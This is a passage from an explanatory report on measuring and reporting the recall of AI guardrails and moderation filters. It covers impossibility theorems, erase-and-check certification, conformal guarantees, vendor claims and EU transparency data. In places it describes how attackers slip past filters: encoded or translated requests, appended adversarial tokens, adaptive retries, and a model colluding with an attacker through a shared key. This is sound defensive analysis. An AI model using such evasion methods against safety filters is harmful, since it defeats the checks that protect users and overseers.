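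The conclusion doesn't apply to filters that read the request along with the answer, because the request may reveal the code. Glukhov and colleagues also leave out filters that use the model's internal calculations. Some of the newer safeguards around Claude and GPT-5.6 use one of these two approaches.

The argument also relies on mere possibility. Any soup recipe *could* be coded instructions for a weapon, but almost none are, so a filter that passes them will rarely be wrong. In ordinary misuse, people mostly ask openly and read the answer without decoding it, and the argument sets no limit on recall for those requests.

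*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that use less computation than the model they guard, as most guardrails do. It proves that for some models, an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from harmless ones. On those prompts, a filter's recall is again roughly equal to its false-positive rate. The harmful and harmless prompts differ, but a fast filter doesn't have enough computing time to find the difference.

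The proof assumes that there are cryptographic puzzles nobody can solve in less than a set amount of computing time. It also assumes that innocent prompts are varied and that the filter doesn't have full access to the model's internals. The filter must accept innocent prompts with high probability, which excludes a filter that blocks everything.

The theorem shows only that some models have this weakness. Ball and colleagues constructed one for the proof, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. They cite a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that was once considered a theoretical curiosity. In 2016 an attacker used it to steal more than $60 million. This example is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it doesn't make the weakness likely in any particular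 product.

This theorem doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but Ball and colleagues argue that an operator who had such a filter and trusted it could use it in place of the untrusted model. A cascade doesn't solve the problem either, because its fast first stage would have to recognise the harmful prompts before the slow second stage could examine them.

Ball and colleagues also prove stronger results under other assumptions. If the model cooperates with the attacker through a shared secret key, even filters more powerful than the model fail. For filters that read answers, they show that for any model, there are a second model and a standard of harm for which no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's answers. Neither the filter nor the model can consult that standard. This result fits harm that appears only when someone acts on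 the answer better than it fits harm visible in the text. Their example is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of clients.

These theorems rule out a proof that an external filter will work for every model and against every attacker, which is a much stronger claim than any operator needs for everyday moderation. They don't limit recall on ordinary misuse. A small filter may easily recognise an open request for help with harassing a colleague, and a filter could catch 99.9% of such requests without contradicting any of the theorems.

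### Exact matching

Some filters come with guarantees, but only for a set of items defined in advance. The simplest compares each item with a list. It catches every exact copy of a listed item that it examines, so we know without a test set that its recall on those copies is 100%. If 60% of the harmful images on a platform are exact copies of listed ones, the platform's overall recall is at least 60%.

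A filter that matches known text or images is guaranteed to catch only exact copies and the variations its software allows for. Glukhov and colleagues note that a text can satisfy every rule about forbidden patterns and still encode something harmful. Matching can also raise false alarms when context matters, as when a list of slurs flags a history lesson that quotes one.

A list of approved items gives a much stronger guarantee. Glukhov and colleagues describe a system that accepts only approved inputs and returns only approved outputs. With 200 approved questions and one approved answer to each, staff could read all 200 answers and confirm that none is harmful. Checking that no series of five questions adds up to something harmful would take much more work, because there are 200⁵ (320 billion) possible series. The system would also be little more than a lookup table, which makes it almost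 as restrictive as the filter that blocks everything.

### Certified robustness

Certified robustness extends a guarantee from exact copies to a defined set of changes. *CluCERT* (2025), for example, certifies that a classifier's verdict on a text will stay the same after any changes an attacker makes to at most d tokens. A larger d means a stronger certificate.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a certified method for filtering prompts when attackers add tokens to the end of a harmful prompt to get it past a model's safeguards. The method runs the filter on the full prompt, then removes the last token and runs it again, repeating this up to a limit, such as 20 tokens. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the number of tokens the attacker added is within the limit, one of the shortened versions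 is the original harmful prompt, so erase-and-check catches the altered prompt whenever the filter would have caught the original.

The filter's recall on altered prompts is therefore at least as high as its recall on unaltered ones. On unaltered prompts from a public set of harmful prompts, recall was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier trained for the task. With a limit of 20 tokens, the Llama 2 version wrongly flagged 3% of harmless prompts, and the classifier version wrongly flagged 2%.

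The certificate preserves recall but doesn't raise it, so it doesn't protect against the 8% of harmful prompts that Llama 2 missed in their original form. It also covers only added tokens. If an attacker rewords or translates the request, the original prompt is no longer in the text, and erasing tokens can't recover it. Several guardrails did worst on attacks of this kind in tests that used a fixed set of disguised prompts.

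The number of checks grows quickly as a certificate covers more kinds of additions. Covering up to 20 tokens added at the end of a prompt takes 21 checks. If the added block can be anywhere in a text of 100 tokens, the filter has to check about 1,800 versions, and if three added tokens can be scattered anywhere, it has to check more than 166,000. Each check is another chance of a false alarm, as is each message in a long conversation. The measured false-alarm rates stayed low, partly because a filter gives similar results for nearly identical texts, and partly because the researchers trained the small classifier on shortened harmless prompts.

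Other methods classify many randomly altered copies of a text and take a vote. If an attacker's changes appear in at most 10% of the copies, the attacker can change at most 10% of the votes, which isn't enough to overturn a verdict that won more than 60% of them. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) gives a certificate based on this kind of margin for changes up to a stated size.

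A certificate can also depend on an estimate. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) analyses SmoothLLM, a defence that runs a model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt. Its certificate requires the operator to estimate from validation data how often an attack still works after a given number of its characters change. The certificate also assumes that the attacker can't adapt to the random changes during a run. If a new type of attack survives the changes more often than the attacks in the validation data, the certificate no longer holds.

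### Conformal guarantees

Conformal risk control is a statistical method that sets a filter's threshold so that its average recall meets a chosen target. For a target of 95%, suppose the operator runs the filter on 299 harmful items, called calibration data, and ranks them by score. The operator sets the filter to flag everything from the 15th-lowest score upward, so it misses the 14 items below. A new harmful item from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 300 places in the combined ranking. The filter misses it only if it lands in the lowest 15 places, so the chance of a miss is at most 15 ÷ 300, or 5%.

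This method works for any filter that returns a score, even a bad one, because the operator can always lower the threshold. It guarantees recall but doesn't limit false alarms. In the two-curve model, 95% recall comes with a false-positive rate of about 9%, and a weaker filter would have a higher rate at the same recall.

The guarantee is also an average in two senses. It averages over calibration samples, so a particular sample may lead to a recall of 93% even though the average over many samples is at least 95%. It averages over inputs too, so a filter can meet the target while doing badly on a rare group, such as encoded requests. An operator who wants a guarantee for that group has to calibrate on it separately.

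Jawad and colleagues use a stricter guarantee, which limits the chance of an unlucky sample. The filter's true recall meets the target with a probability of at least 90%. Their filters are general-purpose language models that receive written instructions and output only "block" or "allow". There is no threshold to adjust, so the researchers vary the instructions instead.

One procedure generates 20 versions of the instructions and tests each on separate labelled data. It keeps the versions whose miss rate is low enough after allowing for chance and for the number of versions tried, then picks the one that lets through the largest number of harmless items. The other procedure uses test results to guide new versions. It gets only restricted feedback from the certification data, because tailoring the instructions to those particular attacks would invalidate the guarantee.

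The table gives results for the second procedure with GPT-5.4 mini as the filter. The test set, BIPIA, contains harmless documents and documents with hidden malicious instructions.

| Guaranteed recall | Recall on new test items | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 22% |
| 80% | 86% | 15% |
| 70% | 82% | 11% |

Recall met the guarantee in every row and in the other settings where the researchers certified a filter. With the first procedure, they could not certify any version in four of 12 settings. Meeting the guarantee also meant blocking many harmless documents, one in nine even at 70%.

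Certifying higher recall also takes much more data. With 20 versions to choose from and no missed attacks, the first procedure needs at least 51 attacks to certify 90% recall and at least 528 to certify 99%, and more in both cases if any attack is missed.

Jawad and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes future attacks come from the same distribution as the calibration data. If the mix of attacks, the users or the model behind the filter changes, the guarantee may no longer hold. An operator who rents that model from another company would therefore have to certify the filter again after an update.

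The guarantee doesn't cover adaptive attackers either, but the researchers tested some of their filters against repeated attempts. With GPT-4o mini as the filter and a guaranteed recall of 90%, at most 7% of attacks got through, even with 100 tries at each. When the filter's instructions came from a standard optimization method that gives no guarantee, 80% got through within 40 tries. The first filter was more robust, but it also blocked 42% of harmless documents.

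## How to read and write a stated recall range

Suppose a provider claims that its guardrail's "recall is 85 to 99 percent, depending on distribution and obfuscation". Giving a range is more honest than giving a single number because it shows that recall varies. But readers can't tell what differed between the test that gave 85% and the test that gave 99%, and "distribution" could refer to subjects, languages, users or dates. At 85% recall, a filter misses 15 of every 100 harmful items, 15 times as many as at 99%.

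### What the range could span

| The range could span | Example | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Input groups | 99% on plain requests, 85% on encoded ones | Recall on any mix of the tested groups is between 85% and 99% |
| Test sets | The best benchmark average is 99%, the worst 85% | Some groups within a test set may be far below 85% |
| Levels of disguise | 99% with no disguise, 85% with the strongest one tried | An attacker with a better disguise may face lower recall |
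| Thresholds | The same items at a restrictive and a permissive setting | The operator can have 99%, but with more false alarms |
| Sampling error | 43 of 45 items caught, with a 95% interval from 85% to 99% | More items of the same kind would narrow the range |

The wording of the claim suggests that recall varied across input groups, test sets or levels of disguise. The provider may also have changed the threshold between tests, and every measured recall has some sampling error.

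A recall range across test sets can hide very low recall on one type of request. For example, a test set might contain 80% plain requests and 20% encoded requests. If the filter catches 99% of the plain requests and 29% of the encoded ones, its recall on the whole set is 85%. If that is its lowest result on any test set, the provider can truthfully publish 85% as the bottom of the range, although the filter misses most encoded requests.

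If a recall range covers different thresholds, the reader needs the false-positive rate at each end. In the two-curve model from the first section, 85% recall comes with a false-positive rate of about 2.5%, and 99% recall with about 25%. On a million harmless messages, that is about 25,000 false alarms at one end and 250,000 at the other, so an operator who can't tolerate 250,000 shouldn't count on 99% recall.

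### The lower end and the midpoint

The 85% is the worst result among the tests someone ran, so another test can lower it but can't raise it. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of attack types, for example, WildGuard caught between 94% and 100% of the attacks in each of the first five types listed. If the researchers had tested only those five, they could honestly have published that range. With the other four types included, the range is 2% to 100%.

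A provider that tests more groups will therefore tend to publish a worse range. A buyer who sees "85% to 99%" from one company and "93% to 99%" from another should find out how many groups each tested before preferring the second. The 85% is also only an estimate. If it comes from 100 items, its 95% confidence interval runs from 77% to 91%, so the true recall for that group could be well below the stated minimum.

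If the range spans two input groups, the midpoint, 92%, is the recall to expect only when half of all harmful requests belong to each group. Suppose 10,000 harmful requests arrive in a month. If 98% are plain, the filter misses about 128. If a working code spreads among users and 70% of the requests are encoded, it misses about 1,080. An estimate based on the midpoint would be 800 misses in either case.

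### What providers publish

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a set of filters called Bedrock Guardrails. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025) gives a blocking rate for harmful content, and the product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, repeats it. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* describes the company's competing service, and Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* describes its filter for jailbreaks and prompt injections. The table compares these with two claims in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card.

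| Provider | What it states | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | The filters help block "up to 88%" of harmful multimodal content | Test set, lowest result, threshold, false-positive rate |
| Microsoft | No estimate of accuracy applies to every use | Recall on any test set |
| OpenAI | The GPT-5.6 monitor's overall recall is 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity | Number of items, intervals, false-positive rate |
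| OpenAI | Cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models | Both totals, amount of traffic, share of blocks that were correct |

"Up to" makes a figure a maximum, so a filter that catches 88% of one type of harmful image and 30% of every other type can be said to block "up to 88%". If 88% is the best result AWS obtained, at least 12% of harmful items got through even then. Customers can configure the thresholds, so the figure must apply to a particular setting, which AWS doesn't name. The figure dates from March 2025 at the latest, and the product page has no date, so a buyer can't tell whether it describes the current filters.

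Such a figure can also change meaning as other people repeat it. Enterprise AI World's *AWS Introduces New Policy Guardrails for Safeguarding GenAI* reports that the filters detect harmful content with "up to 88% accuracy". Accuracy also counts correct decisions on harmless items, so if one message in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate. AWS itself advertises "up to 99% accuracy" for a different part of the product, which checks whether a model's answers are factually correct. A hurried reader could easily mistake that figure for the harm filters' recall.

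Microsoft says it gives no figure because accuracy depends on the customer's use and data. That is true of every guardrail, and Microsoft could still publish recall on a named test set with a warning about other data. Its documents do include some information that AWS's pages lack: definitions of four severity levels, a warning that longer texts give less accurate results, and a list of the eight languages in which Microsoft trained and tested Prompt Shields, with a note that quality may vary in others.

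Microsoft tells customers to measure their own false-positive and false-negative rates and suggests starting with about 50 texts or images per category. That is enough to find a serious failure, but if all 50 are harmful and the filter catches 47, the confidence interval for recall still runs from 84% to 98%, almost as wide as the invented range.

OpenAI's recall figures for its two-stage monitor are the most informative of the four claims. OpenAI reports them separately for biology and cybersecurity, and for prompts and answers, and it describes where the test conversations came from. But the new card omits precision, which the GPT-5 card reported alongside recall a year earlier, so readers can't tell how many harmless conversations the monitor flags at 80.6% recall.

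### Ten times more blocked

OpenAI's "ten times" refers to the volume blocked, which can grow tenfold without the guardrail catching a larger share of harm. That share, the recall, can rise tenfold only if it started at 10% or lower.

Suppose the earlier safeguards blocked 1,000 requests a month, 500 of them harmful, and missed another 500 harmful requests. Their recall was 50%. On the same traffic, a perfect filter would catch all 1,000 harmful requests, so a filter that blocks 10,000 must block at least 9,000 that are harmless by the old definition. If the number of harmful requests also grew tenfold, however, the old filter could have blocked ten times as many requests without any improvement.

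OpenAI describes its new approach as more conservative. Its monitor now restricts some dual-use work, such as large-scale searches for software vulnerabilities, to users in a program for vetted security professionals. OpenAI also acknowledges that the safeguards can hinder legitimate users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. In OpenAI's offline tests, the monitor's second stage performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. Much of the increase therefore probably comes from a wider definition of what to block and a greater willingness to block borderline requests. New activation classifiers may also have raised recall, but we can't tell by how much from the tenfold figure.

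A cautious launch may well be right for a model with new cybersecurity skills. To show that the new safeguards caught more harm, OpenAI could run them and the old ones on the same labelled conversations and publish the recall and false-positive rate of each.

### The case for and against disclosure

Providers have some good reasons to withhold details. If a provider published a table showing that a filter catches 99% of requests in English and 20% in Bengali, attackers would know to use Bengali. Without the table, they could discover this by trying several languages, but they would trigger alarms along the way. This concern is strongest for weapons and other severe harms, where one success may be enough.

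Test data can be sensitive too. It is often illegal even to possess images of child abuse, as François and colleagues note in their proposal for child-safety classifiers, so a provider can't publish its test set for others to check. Tests also lose their value once developers can tune a model to them. SecureBio, which runs private biological-risk tests on AI models, gives developers only summary statistics so that they can't optimise for individual tasks. The trade association techUK (2024) reported that the UK's AI safety institute would, for a similar reason, keep details of its methods confidential but publish selected results.

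These reasons justify keeping test items and working attacks secret, but not leaving out the number of items, the date of the test, the unit or the false-positive rate, none of which gives an attacker much help. Secrecy can also conceal weak tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* looks at tests of models' dangerous knowledge, not of filters, and finds many of the methods opaque. It says the danger of spreading hazardous information may explain some of this opacity, but probably not all of it.

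Companies also disagree about what is safe to publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included useful details that the other two left out. One company's decision to publish a detail weakens a competitor's claim that it has to withhold the same kind of information.

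Withholding results makes the filters harder to use well. François and colleagues describe safety teams that can't find out where a tool fails, and so set thresholds incorrectly, assign human reviewers to the wrong content or abandon the tool. Buyers have little power to demand better information because they have few alternatives. For example, fewer than five commercial classifiers look for child abuse images that aren't already in a database.

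As a compromise, the provider could publish the worst group's recall, with its count and interval, without naming the group. Readers would know that the filter has a serious weakness, and the provider could give customers the details under a confidentiality agreement. A better remedy is to let outside evaluators see everything and publish what they find. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* accepts that some details are commercially sensitive, but recommends that developers share their case for the safeguards with third parties and publish a version of it, redacted if necessary.

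OpenAI did much of this for GPT-5.6. Besides UK AISI, four private organisations tested the safeguards for more than a month, and they too could see the monitor's reasoning and verdicts. An outside organisation with that access and a labelled set of requests could have measured recall by input group. But OpenAI asked the private testers to focus on universal jailbreaks, so the card describes the attacks outsiders found and OpenAI's fixes, with no independent recall figure. An agreement with an outside evaluator should specify which numbers the evaluator will publish, including unflattering ones.

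### A reporting template

A recall claim needs about nine pieces of information. In the next table, the right-hand column rewrites the invented claim with invented details.

| Field | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Message, conversation or account, and what counts as a flag | One user message; a flag blocks it |
| Policy and labels | The definition of harm, who applied it and how often they disagreed | Company policy of March 2026 on malware, weapons and fraud; two reviewers labelled each message, and a third settled the 4% on which they disagreed |
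| Test sources and dates | Where the items came from, when, and any overlap with training data | April 2026; 600 harmful messages from user reports and 700 that contractors disguised, each from a different original; no known overlap |
| Threshold and false-positive rate | The setting and its error rate on harmless items | Default setting; 160 flags on 20,000 ordinary harmless messages, or 0.8% (interval 0.7% to 0.9%) |
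| Recall by input group | Items caught, items tested and an interval for each group | See the next table |
| Worst-group recall | The lowest result among the groups tested | 85%, for encoded requests |
| Attacker effort | Time, skill, feedback and number of attempts | One attempt per message, with disguises chosen in advance; no adaptive test |
| Coverage | The share of traffic that the filter examines | 97% of messages; the rest pass unexamined when the filter is overloaded |
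| Known gaps | Untested conditions and known weaknesses | Harm spread over several messages, languages beyond the five tested, prompts with documents attached |

| Input group | Caught | Tested | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 594 | 600 | 99% | 98% to 99.5% |
| Paraphrased | 285 | 300 | 95% | 92% to 97% |
| Translated into five languages | 184 | 200 | 92% | 87% to 95% |
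| Encoded | 170 | 200 | 85% | 79% to 89% |

The original 85% and 99% remain, but a buyer can now use them to estimate recall for the requests they expect. Suppose 90% of those harmful requests are plain, 5% are paraphrased, 4% are translated and 1% are encoded. The expected recall on examined messages is then 98.4%. If harm is equally common in unexamined messages, the filter catches about 95.4% of all harmful requests. The buyer can also expect about 8,000 false alarms per million harmless messages examined.

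"No adaptive test" is an acceptable entry. It leaves a buyer worried about determined attackers with no figure to rely on, but the original claim left them in the same position without telling them. A provider that has only enough space for a sentence or two could write:

> In April 2026, the filter caught 99% of 600 plain harmful messages and 85% of 200 encoded ones, the lowest rate of the four groups tested. At the setting we used, it flags 0.8% of ordinary harmless messages. We have not tested it against attackers who adapt.

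A provider can fill in every field and still mislead readers, for instance by choosing only easy groups. The template makes this easier to notice, because a buyer whose users write in Bengali can see whether Bengali is on the list. Completing the template also costs money. A small company may not be able to label 1,300 harmful messages, but it can label 60 and report an interval that reflects the smaller sample.

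### Model cards and safeguard principles

The template resembles a model card, a format that Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2019. Most of the more than two million models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, now have some documentation of this kind. But a card that reports a single average can leave out nearly everything a reader needs to interpret a recall figure.

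The proposal by François and colleagues is more specific about input groups. They suggest that developers of child-safety classifiers report results separately for photographs and AI-generated images, and report error rates by skin tone, gender, age and region. They also want buyers to know how a classifier works. Some developers train on confirmed abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age. A filter of the second type may miss images in which the child's face isn't visible, so it needs testing on such images. OpenAI's later card for its image classifier shows why breakdowns by group are useful, because recall was much lower for images tagged as showing Black children.

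UK AISI's principles cover a whole set of safeguards. Developers state what the safeguards must achieve and against which attackers, describe the safeguards, collect evidence, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether all of this is sufficient. The recall template belongs to the evidence step. It has no pass mark, so a provider could fill it in perfectly for a filter that isn't good enough. The principles address this by requiring developers to set the requirement before looking at the results. They also treat evidence as going out of date, which is a good reason to put an expiry date on a recall claim.

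For biological misuse, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* comes closest to the template. It recommends shared benchmarks, results for each category of risk and false-positive rates on harmless prompts. It also recommends separate reports for each major way of offering a model, since a model's safeguards may differ by platform or customer. OpenAI, for example, gives vetted security researchers a more permissive configuration than it gives the public, so one recall figure can't describe both. A provider with several configurations should fill in the template once for each.

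Related standards cover the models themselves. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results, developed with 23 experts from government, companies and research. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) separates what an evaluation tests from what its findings can establish. A provider that applied this distinction to guardrails would not present the refusal rate of a whole product as the recall of its filter.

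### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated content moderation. It exempts small companies unless they run a very large platform. The rule covers services that moderate what users post, such as social networks, so it doesn't necessarily apply to a guardrail around a chatbot. But it is a useful large-scale trial of compulsory recall reporting.

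Article 15 doesn't specify which indicators to use. For the first half of 2025, TikTok (2025) reported an "accuracy rate of 99.2%". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template that requires accuracy, precision and recall for each moderation system. Very large platforms must also break the figures down by official EU language. In its first report under the new rules, for the second half of 2025, TikTok gave an accuracy of 91.8% and a recall of 93.8%. Its error rate is unlikely to have risen tenfold in six months, so the two accuracy figures probably measure different things.

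*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first reports from eight platforms. Reported recall ranges from 0.15% for user content on YouTube to 99.96% for advertisements on the same site. Facebook reported 52%.

The three measures also make it possible to estimate what share of the tested items broke the rules. With p for that share, r for recall and P for precision, missed violations make up p(1 − r) of all items and false alarms make up p·r(1 − P)/P. Together these are all the errors, so they must equal one minus the accuracy a. Solving for p gives

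p = (1 − a) ÷ (1 − 2r + r/P)

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, user content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | over 100% |

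This calculation assumes that a platform's three figures describe the same items. For Snapchat they can't, because the calculation puts the share of violations above 100%. Snapchat may have averaged figures from several systems. If the assumption holds for TikTok, nearly everything in its test broke the rules, which suggests that the items came mostly from content already suspected of breaking them. Such a test leaves out violations that nobody noticed, so TikTok's 93.8% and LinkedIn's 87% aren't comparable. On YouTube, a filter that never flagged anything would also have been 98.9% accurate.

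The Commission's instructions may have caused some of this confusion. The Commission asks platforms for recall "for automatically removed content". Taken literally, this would always be 100%, because the software caught every violation in that set. Platforms therefore have to divide by some other set of violations, and the template doesn't specify which. YouTube's 0.15%, for instance, might be the videos that software removed without human help as a share of all violations. The template has a context column where platforms must explain their indicators, but no separate field for the number of items tested, the threshold or the false-positive rate.

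Many platforms didn't follow the rule on languages either. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of its content. A platform may therefore be unable to report the input groups a regulator asks for until it changes what it records.

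Outsiders also need a way to check the figures. YouTube reported that it took about 30 million moderation actions on user content on its own initiative under its terms of service, but Trujillo and colleagues found only about 170,000 such actions in the Commission's database, where platforms must record each decision. Article 37 of the Act requires independent audits, which Zornetta (2026) considers one of its most significant innovations because critics have long seen platforms' transparency reports as public relations. To check a recall figure, an auditor would need to examine the labelled items and draw a new sample that includes content the filter didn't flag. Checking that the platform had filled in the template would not show whether it had used the right denominator.
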